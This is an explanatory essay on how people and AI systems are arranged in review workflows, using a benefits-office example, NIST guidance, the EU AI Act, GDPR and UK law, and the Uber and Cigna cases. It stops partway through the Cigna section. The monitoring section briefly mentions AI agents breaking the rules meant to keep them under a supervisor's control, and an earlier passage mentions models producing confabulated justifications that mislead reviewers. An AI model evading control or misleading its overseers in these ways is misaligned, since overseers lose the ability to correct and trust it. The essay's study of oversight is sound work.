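# Human-AI configuration in review workflows: how the arrangement of people and AI systems affects oversight

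## What human-AI configuration means and how review workflows are arranged

Human-AI configuration is the arrangement of people and an AI system in a task: who does which part, in what order, and who can stop the result. It matters most in review workflows, where a person checks an AI system's output, or an AI system checks a person's, before it takes effect.

A benefits office might use a language model to read each claimant's file and draft a letter saying whether they qualify and how much the office will pay. A clerk opens each draft and approves it, edits it or sends it back before any letter goes out. On paper, the office has human oversight because someone with the power to intervene is deliberately monitoring the system to reduce harm.

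The clerk's approval doesn't guarantee that she has caught any errors. Suppose a draft uses last year's figure for the rent allowance. She will probably notice if she has this year's table open, a few minutes to spare, and no supervisor asking why her queue is slow. Under worse conditions, the same clerk checking the same model may well approve the letter. Accepting AI output that should have been rejected is called over-reliance. One common explanation for it is automation bias, which is excessive deference to an automated system. She can also make the opposite mistake. If an early error has made her distrust the system, she may redo a correct calculation by hand and get it wrong. Unwarranted reluctance to use an automated system's output is called algorithm aversion.

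### The NIST definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards, lists human-AI configuration among twelve risks that generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) creates or makes worse. The list appears in the generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024). NIST defines the risk as "arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can lead the person to wrongly treat the system as human-like, or can result in algorithm aversion (NIST writes "algorithmic aversion"), automation bias, over-reliance or emotional entanglement.

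NIST describes two opposite failures that matter for review work, aversion to AI output and excessive deference to it. Experts who know their own field may not know how AI systems work, and so may reject useful output and deprive themselves or others of its benefits. As the technology grows more complex and reliable, people may also come to rely on it too much, or rate its content above that of other sources without good reason. NIST adds that this automation bias can aggravate other risks, including confabulation, its term for false content that a model presents with confidence. In the benefits office, an invented figure in a draft causes harm only if a clerk approves it, which is more likely when the clerk relies too much on the system.

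NIST includes emotional entanglement in the same risk, but it has little bearing on review because it is more of a concern with companion chatbots than with software that drafts letters.

NIST also offers, in a footnote, one possible grouping of its twelve risks, which places human-AI configuration under misuse by humans. This is odd, because a clerk who approves a wrong letter at the end of a long queue is using the system as her office set it up, not misusing it. The footnote's category attributes the problem to her, although the word "arrangements" in the definition suggests that the risk lies in the office's setup.

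The phrase "human-AI configuration" is ambiguous in a second way. In its list of risks, NIST's generative AI profile uses it for something that goes wrong. Under Govern 3.2, the same document uses it neutrally, saying that organisations should have policies that define and differentiate roles "for human-AI configurations and oversight of AI systems". The neutral sense is older and appears in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the general framework of January 2023 that the profile supplements, where configurations range from fully autonomous to fully manual. The neutral sense is the one that helps in thinking about review. Under it, every organisation that uses AI has a configuration, whether or not anyone chose it.

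### Counting both kinds of failure

A reviewer can fail by accepting wrong AI outputs or by wrongly changing correct ones. Both failures can be measured on a set of items whose right answers are known. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. People often confuse these with the override rate, which is the share of all AI outputs that the reviewer changes.

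Suppose the model drafts ten letters and four are wrong. Two clerks each review all ten and change three.

| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong drafts changed, out of 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct drafts changed, out of 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 25% |
| False override rate | 0% | 33% |
| Override rate | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong letters sent | 1 | 5 |

The last row assumes that every change to a wrong draft corrects it and every change to a correct draft makes it wrong. Without a reviewer, the office would have sent four wrong letters. With Clerk B reviewing, it sent more than four, even though Clerk B looked as busy as Clerk A.

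In general, let W be the number of wrong drafts, R the number of correct ones, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. After review the office sends

W(1 − c) + Rf

wrong letters, so review reduces errors only if Wc is greater than Rf. For the ten letters above that means 4c must exceed 6f. The condition becomes much harsher when errors are rare. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, c must exceed 99f, and a clerk who catches every single error still does net harm once she spoils more than about 1% of the correct drafts.

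This arithmetic gives all errors equal weight, but no benefits office would. Someone whose claim is wrongly refused can lose their home, while a small overpayment costs the office a little money, so it may be sensible to accept several needless changes to prevent one wrongful refusal. To make that trade, the office has to weight the two terms by the harm each kind of error does.

The rates also don't show why a reviewer made errors. A low catch rate is consistent with automation bias, but equally with a clerk who had forty seconds per letter or never saw the current rent table. A high false override rate may reflect algorithm aversion or a clerk's misunderstanding of the rules. These causes need different remedies (better training doesn't help a clerk who has no time), which is a reason to be careful about calling every missed error "automation bias".

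### What NIST suggests organisations do

The framework divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and the generative AI profile lists numbered suggestions for each. Three of them relate most directly to review.

In action GV-3.2-003, NIST suggests that organisations define acceptable-use policies for their human-AI configurations (for example, chatbots and decision-making tasks), with criteria for the queries an application should refuse. The benefits office's policy might allow the model to draft award letters but not refusals, and require a named clerk to approve every letter before it is sent.

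Action MP-3.4-005 calls for systems that continually track the outcomes of human-AI configurations so that the organisation can refine them. MP-3.4-004 suggests testing human proficiency separately from the AI's capabilities. This is sound advice, because a model's high score does not show that a reviewer can spot the mistakes it still makes.

In action MS-4.2-004, NIST calls on organisations to monitor and document cases in which human operators or other systems override the AI's decisions. The measures in the table above could fit here, but the only question NIST attaches to these cases is whether the overrides relate to content provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed. The action is tagged with the information integrity risk but not with human-AI configuration. This is probably because the working group behind the profile concentrated on governance,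 content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, and most of the suggestions follow those four themes.

A log of overrides has another weakness that changing the tag would not fix. Clerk A and Clerk B would produce logs of the same length, and neither log would contain the wrong letters that the clerk approved. NIST says in its 2023 framework's appendix on human-AI interaction that it may be useful to collect data on how often and why people overrule a deployed system. A supervisor could at least start to tell the two clerks apart from their recorded reasons, but the approved errors would still be missing.

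NIST's generative AI profile also suggests that organisations list human oversight roles and responsibilities in their inventories of AI systems, and include the human-AI configurations they expect in their plans for measuring risk. Its action on human moderation comes closest to advice on where reviewers belong. It recommends that organisations use people to review generated content where appropriate, in line with their own configuration policies, and in settings where AI models demonstrably perform poorly. The profile also acknowledges that generative AI may need additional human review and different levels of oversight from other AI tools.

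All of this is voluntary, unlike the duties of human oversight that some laws impose. NIST describes the framework as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", a catalogue of outcomes and approaches that organisations adapt to their own case. The profile identifies the risk and recommends that organisations define roles and monitor results, but it does not specify whether the clerk should work out the award before she sees the draft, or how many letters she can sensibly read in an hour.

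By mid-2026, NIST had posted a notice on the web page for its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* that it was revising the framework, so the text may change. The page still had the July 26, 2024 release of the generative AI profile. In April 2026, NIST also published a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

An executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The order does not require agencies to change earlier documents, according to a notice NIST has added to its older research pages, so the 2024 profile still uses the term "human-AI configuration".

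### Five ways to arrange the work

Even when a person and an AI system are each competent, how they are arranged can determine whether they do better together than apart. NIST notes that in some conditions, such as perceptual judgment tasks, the AI can amplify human biases, making their joint decisions more biased than those of the person or the AI alone. If an organisation accounts for such variation when it sets up the team, the two can complement each other and improve the overall result.

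The same appendix distinguishes AI systems that decide on their own, systems that defer to a human expert, and systems that give a human decision maker an additional opinion. That scale is rather coarse and has no obvious place for the clerk, who neither decides from scratch nor hears a second opinion. Most review workflows follow one of five patterns, and a good way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

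In the simplest pattern, the AI advises and a person decides. For example, when a benefits officer opens a claim, the system shows a score or a recommendation such as "refuse, income above the limit". The officer considers it alongside the rest of the file and records her decision. The claim stays undecided until she does. She can fail either by accepting the recommendation without examining it or by rejecting it when it is right.

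When the AI drafts and a person approves, the model reads the file and writes the whole letter, the clerk approves, edits or returns it, and the office sends what she approved. The letter still isn't sent if she does nothing, but agreeing is now much easier than disagreeing, because approving takes one click and correcting takes work. A less visible change is that she looks up the rent allowance only if she decides to check it, whereas she would have to look it up to write the letter herself. A programmer who approves AI-written code is in much the same position.

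Triage means using a score or a rule to decide which items a person reviews and how closely. The system scores every draft, sends those above some threshold to a clerk, and releases the rest unread. A selected letter waits until the clerk acts, while an unselected one goes out whatever she does. The workflow's catch rate is therefore the share of wrong drafts that reach the clerk multiplied by the share of those that she catches. If four of the ten letters are wrong, the rule sends her three of those four, and she catches two, her own catch rate is 67% but the office's is 50%. A manager who measures only the clerk's catch rate will miss the wrong letter that the rule let through.

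The roles can also be reversed, so that a person does the work and an AI critic comments on it. The clerk writes the letter, the system compares it with the file and flags a doubtful figure, and the clerk accepts or dismisses the comment before sending the letter. If she ignores the comment, her own version goes out. She is now judging the AI's comment, so a false override means dismissing a comment that was right. She over-relies on the system if she changes a correct figure because the system flagged it, or if she takes the absence of comments as proof that the letter is sound and stops checking her own work.

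Finally, a person may monitor the system and interrupt it. The system sends letters by itself while a supervisor watches a dashboard or running log and can pause it. This is the only pattern in which every letter goes out if the supervisor does nothing. It is common with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with little instruction between them. A failure particular to this pattern is that the system may break the rules meant to keep it under the supervisor's control. Voluntary federal guidance for developers of frontier AI now addresses such cases during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, the recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behaviour, and confirming containment before agents resume work.

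Practitioners often reduce these patterns to two phrases. A human is "in the loop" if a person must act before the output takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system proceeds while a person supervises. Regulators use the terms too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has a framework for its examiners, OCC (2026), with a section on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. The framework covers banks' use of AI in activities including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. "In the loop" can describe very different jobs, such as an officer who decides a claim with AI advice and a clerk who approves three hundred drafts a day.

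Real workflows also mix the patterns. A separate NIST taxonomy, AI 200-1, describes a human-AI task as a combination of one or more activities for which people use AI. The benefits office could use AI to triage incoming claims, draft routine awards, and critique the refusals that clerks still write themselves. An error may then pass through two or three checks of quite different strength before it reaches a claimant.

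### What can vary within an arrangement

Two offices can use the same pattern and get different results. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US National Academies, lists several features of the interaction that can significantly affect joint performance: how much control the AI system has over a task, when it has that control, how finely people can divide the control, and how authority is split between the person and the system. These can shift over time, so an office where a clerk at first read every draft may drift towards supervising a stream of letters. Five variables matter most in review.

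Review workflows also differ in whether the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer (human-first) or after (AI-first). An officer who receives advice can work in either order, though judging first takes some extra time. Drafting is AI-first almost by definition, since the draft exists to save the clerk from writing, but the office could have her enter the amount she expects before she opens the letter. When the AI acts as a critic, the order is human-first because the AI comes in after the person has done the work. Experiments on automation bias have tested whether judging first helps.

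The information on the screen also affects the review. The clerk may see only the letter, or the letter beside the claimant's file, or a confidence score and an explanation as well. Adding information does not always help, because NIST warns that a generative model can produce confabulated reasoning or citations to support its answer, which may mislead people into trusting it more. The clerk can check the letter against a source she can open, but a fluent justification from the same model may give her no independent way to check it. NIST also observes that people interpret AI output and explanations differently, depending on their preferences, traits and skills.

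A fixed staff can review more items only by spending less time on each. In an eight-hour day, a clerk can give one minute each to 480 letters or ten minutes each to 48. Under triage, the office makes this choice openly when it sets the threshold. Under drafting with universal approval, it makes the same choice without noticing whenever the number of drafts grows and the number of clerks does not. In monitoring, the time that matters is how long an action can still be undone. A supervisor who can recall a letter within the hour can still correct a mistake, while one who learns of a payment after it has cleared cannot. Some systems may need no human oversight, and NIST gives the example of models that improve video compression.

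Workflows also differ in how much authority the reviewer has to reject the AI's output. The clerk may be able to stop a letter outright, only edit its wording, or only flag it to a supervisor who usually sends it anyway. An officer with an AI adviser may be free to depart from the recommendation, or may need a second signature to do so. Reviewers' willingness to use their authority also depends on how much work a rejection takes. If the clerk has to write a justification for each rejection but not for an approval, rejecting takes more work, and that work becomes harder to fit in as the queue grows. When it published the framework in 2023, NIST said that the degree to which people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output" needed further study.

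## The view that a person should review every consequential decision

On this view, a decision that could take away someone's home, job or liberty should not take effect until a person has judged it. An AI system may score the case or draft the answer, as long as someone with the power to reject its work considers the case first. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that no computer should decide by itself on something that seriously affects a person's life.

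The most practical argument is that a person can see context the system lacks. Suppose a claimant's income for March is over the limit, so the benefits office's system recommends refusal. A letter in her file explains that her employer paid six months of withheld wages at once. A clerk who reads it will see that she is no better off than in February. This argument is weaker now because a language model can read the letter too. But some relevant information is never added to the file, such as what the claimant told someone at the front desk.

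Defenders also want someone to answer for the decision. A supervisor or a tribunal can ask the clerk why she refused the claim, and her employer can discipline her if she has no good reason, which it can't do to a model. If a model decides instead, the office and its supplier may still be liable, but responsibility may be divided among so many people who built, bought and configured the system that none of them has to explain this one refusal. The argument only works if the clerk had a real choice. Blaming her is unfair and fixes nothing if she had forty seconds to review the claim and no power to stop the letter.

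A claimant may also want to contest the decision. She can tell a clerk that the figure is wrong, or that it is right but misleading, and the clerk can reconsider. A form that feeds new data into the same model lets her correct the figure, but gives her little chance to argue that the rule does not suit her case well.

Defenders of review also make a moral argument. They think an institution with power over people owes each of them consideration by a person, much as a court owes a defendant a hearing even when the evidence is overwhelming. A claimant could therefore complain that nobody had considered her case, even if the system made fewer mistakes than any clerk. Proof that reviewers miss most errors would badly damage the argument from context but would hardly affect this one. The moral argument does require more of the clerk, though, because a clerk who approves a letter unread hasn't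 considered the claimant's case either.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. A system that helps decide benefit claims would probably count as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14* covers human oversight in five paragraphs (European Commission text, consolidated as at 27 July 2026).

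Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might design the benefits software to block a letter until the clerk has opened the claimant's file, or instruct the office to have a second clerk check a sample of refusals.

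Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below applies each item to the benefits office.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for the clerk |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows it misreads handwritten payslips, and notices when refusals double in a week |
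| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Her training warns her that she will tend to accept the draft |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 0.8 measures |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can write the letter herself |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt outgoing letters without losing half-finished claims |

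Item (b) names automation bias, particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. It requires the provider only to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency. A clerk who is fully aware of it can still approve last year's rent figure at the end of a long queue, and the provider doesn't control the queue.

These four paragraphs don't require a person to review every decision before it takes effect. An office might well comply with them if it sent letters automatically while a trained supervisor watched a dashboard and had a stop button within reach. The Act makes human judgment a condition of acting only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification (for example, matching faces in a crowd against a database). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority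 have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each of those two people would reject 70% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same false match only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so together they stop 91%. If they look at the same blurred photograph beside the same high similarity score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the combined figure could fall towards 70%. The second check also increases wrongful rejections. If each person independently rejects 5% of true matches, together they reject almost 10%.

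Much depends on what "separately" means, and paragraph 5 doesn't specify whether the second verifier may know the first one's answer. According to the Act's recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two verifiers may come from one organisation or several, and one may be the person operating the system.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

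### The deployer's duties, and when they begin

The deployer controls most of the conditions that determine whether a clerk catches errors. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An office could reasonably read "support" to include enough time for each letter, though the Act doesn't specify this. The Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

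Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and essential services, they must tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them. This notice matters for the argument about objections because claimants can hardly challenge a system if they don't know it is being used.

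Article 26 also limits the police exemption from the two-person rule. When police use a system to identify someone from footage after the event, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. This still requires one human check, which is closer to the view that a person should review every consequential decision than anything in Article 14 outside paragraph 5.

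As of November 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the core of Article 26. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text as amended, has the same wording on competence, training and authority.

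The Act applies to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A private insurer could therefore keep using an old system indefinitely without taking on these duties. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so a public benefits office that installs its software in 2027 may have about three years to comply.

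### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

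The rule applies straightforwardly to the Uber case because no person was involved in the decisions. According to IO+, Uber's systems deactivated accounts when they detected possible fraud or when a driver's ratings fell below a threshold, and the company did not adequately tell drivers that these decisions were automated. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 and the duty to inform people as the legal basis. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says it will appeal. It also says it ended the two practices in 2021 and 2022 and now uses human reviews, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

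The word "solely" is harder to apply when a person signs every decision but almost always follows the score. For example, if a lender's clerk signs a refusal for every applicant below a certain credit score, those applicants get the same answer they would have got without her.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), holds that reviewers need the authority to override the system and the confidence that nobody will penalise them for it. If they routinely agree with the output and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed it, the law may in effect treat their decisions as solely automated.

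Both parts of that test are needed. If the system is right 99% of the time, a careful clerk and a careless one will both agree with it about 99% of the time. The regulator can't distinguish them by override rate, so it has to look for other evidence that the clerk assessed the case, such as her notes or the time she spent in the file.

### How the UK rules have changed

The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The old rule prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with narrow exceptions. The new rules are more permissive and rely on safeguards. The ICO calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on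 draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026).

Parliament also put meaningful involvement into the statute. The section for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO uses the same test for other organisations in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (31 March 2026).

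There is less agreement on what makes involvement meaningful. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers are expected to ensure that a person is actively and genuinely involved, can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority to change the outcome. Even a careful clerk would fail this test if she opened the file only after the decision letter had gone out. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, also refers to evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

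When a decision is solely automated, the safeguards include a right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. In a post on these rights, the ICO quotes European guidance that the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person has supplied. This is a fairly demanding standard for a review, but the organisation only has to provide one case by case.

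Under the new rule, the benefits office could refuse a claim automatically and involve a person only if the claimant objects. That person can hear her and answer for the result. But a claimant who is ill, or who assumes that the computer must be right, may never object, and then nobody considers her case. For someone who believes that a person should review every consequential decision, this is a real loss. Supporters of the rule can reply that a thorough review of the contested cases is worth more than a glance at all of them. That depends on who objects, and the people with the strongest cases may not be the ones who do.

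The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is still unfinished. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO had indicated a final version would follow in the summer. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

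### Abilities without a catch rate

Neither the oversight articles of the AI Act nor the tests of meaningful involvement set a minimum catch rate. Clerk A and Clerk B, from the earlier example of ten letters, could have the same training, override button and authority to use it. An inspector checking those items would pass both, even though Clerk B's review did more harm than good.

A defender can fairly point out that Article 14 calls for people to oversee systems "effectively", and that Clerk B's review plainly isn't effective. But the office couldn't know in advance how good its review had to be. To prove that the review was ineffective, a regulator would need figures that neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires the office to collect.

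The better reply is that a statute should not set a required catch rate. A rate that is tolerable for benefit letters might be reckless for cancer scans, and technical standards and guidance can set different figures for different uses. They would also have to limit the false override rate, because a clerk who rejects every draft has a perfect catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Clerk B would pass a checklist but could fail an experiment that gave her letters with known errors.

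The standards are not yet available. Lawmakers cited the standards' "delayed preparation" as one reason the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on a group of provisions that includes Articles 14 and 26. The Omnibus adds a requirement for separate guidelines, due by 1 August 2027, on the overlap between the Act and existing product law.

McClune (2026) complains in a November opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that the Act requires a competent person with authority but that nobody explains how to provide one or enforce the requirement. This is a little too strong, because Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. Still, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives an agreed EU figure for how many errors an office's clerks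 must catch.

The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must support its development, and the Future of Privacy Forum quotes a new sentence under which they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but the change suggests that lawmakers are reluctant to hold organisations to a measured level of human performance.

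Even a good standard may not address the causes of a low catch rate. The standards now in preparation are meant to help providers comply. They could require a software company to test how many wrong drafts ordinary clerks catch when they use its interface. But a clerk who did well in that test with ten minutes per letter may do much worse with one minute, and the benefits office decides how many letters she gets.

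## The view that human review often gives false assurance

Some critics have a deeper objection to oversight rules than the lack of a required catch rate. They think a requirement for human review can do harm, because people come to trust a system that nobody is effectively checking. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Policies rely on reviewers to catch an AI system's errors, and people cannot do this reliably.
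2. The reviewer's presence still makes the system look safe to officials, courts and members of the public who might otherwise object to it.
3. When the system causes harm, the blame falls on the reviewer, who had little control over it, and misses the people who chose and designed it.

The critics conclude that a policy of human review can help flawed systems get adopted and protect those responsible for them. Their argument depends on people believing that the review works, as well as on the review being poor. If everyone knew that an office's clerks missed most errors, the office might still keep them for the few they caught, but nobody would be falsely reassured.

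### Why checking a machine is hard

Doubts about people's ability to check automated systems are older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control. Engineers automated what they could and left the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can probably tick a box marked "I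 have checked this letter" without taking in what the letter says.

Operators who no longer run the process lose practice, which makes it hard for them to take over. They usually step in after something has gone wrong, when the work requires more skill than usual.

Bainbridge's most damaging point is that engineers install a system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which she called "an impossible task". If human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it can pick out the system's bad ones.

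Bainbridge's argument that the reviewer's task is impossible is weakest where the reviewer can look up the correct answer, as a clerk in a benefits office often can. A clerk who suspects that a draft letter uses last year's rent figure can open this year's table, and comparing two numbers is much easier than writing the letter. The argument is strongest for predictions. If the system predicts that a claimant will commit fraud next year, the clerk has no table to check and can only compare the prediction with her own forecast, which may well be less accurate.

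Bainbridge's operators also had to act quickly, whereas a clerk usually has more time. She ended by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. She also suggested remedies, such as a short period of manual control in each shift, and computers that make decisions using methods and at a speed the operator can follow.

### How blame reaches the reviewer

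A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology rather than the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled Volvo's own safety features, which might have stopped the car in time. Within days, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably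 not at fault and would not rule out charges against the driver.

Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

The case is only a partial example of blame without control. The court heard that the driver had been streaming a TV programme at the time, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the main cause, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. But the NTSB also said that Uber's development decisions had contributed, and that its software did not address "operators' automation complacency". Monitoring a car that nearly always drives itself properly is very close to the job Bainbridge thought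 nobody could do well for more than half an hour. The driver was convicted, and it seems fair to hold her responsible for watching television, but it seems equally fair to hold Uber responsible for a safety plan that depended on her never losing attention.

Elish acknowledges that operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed a wrong series of commands very quickly. The press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had assigned the fault, and that the technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. If she is right, reviewers are most exposed to blame when they could in principle have seen the error. A clerk with the whole file on her screen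 would look more culpable than one who sees only the letter, even if both had forty seconds to review the case.

### Policies that depend on the reviewer

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight. Twenty-three are laws or bills, and eight are official guidance. The other ten are manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted all 41 by what they require or recommend.

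| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can escape the rule by adding a person in name only |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override the algorithm when it is right |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely, and its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

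The UK's newer test of meaningful human involvement addresses the objection in the first row but runs into the one in the third.

Green cites cases of people trusting an algorithm too much and cases of people overriding one badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, typically to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Such an override can be justified, because a judge may know something that the score leaves out. But Green also cites the finding that judges often treat Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score, and that disparity is harder to defend.

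Green also reports an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The critics' first premise is therefore too strong if it means that people can never do this checking. Green's evidence better supports the claim that they often don't.

Green's best example of false assurance is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this. If the score never changes a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, its errors matter. The court took reassurance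 from the judges' discretion, even though that discretion didn't make the score more accurate.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit also shows blame shifting from a system to the people who relied on it. Police arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said that facial recognition had not failed, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, who could have investigated more carefully, but neither the chief nor the vendors were held accountable in the same way for deploying such an inaccurate system.

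In Green's documents, officials point to the human reviewer when they defend a system. This doesn't establish that they would have rejected the system if nobody had promised a review, since some agencies may have wanted the software enough to buy it anyway.

### A doctor's signature on 300,000 denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were rejecting claims with hardly any review. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna kept a list called PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) of the tests and treatments it would cover for each illness. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

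Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours for all the doctors combined, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take roughly one working week at the average speed.

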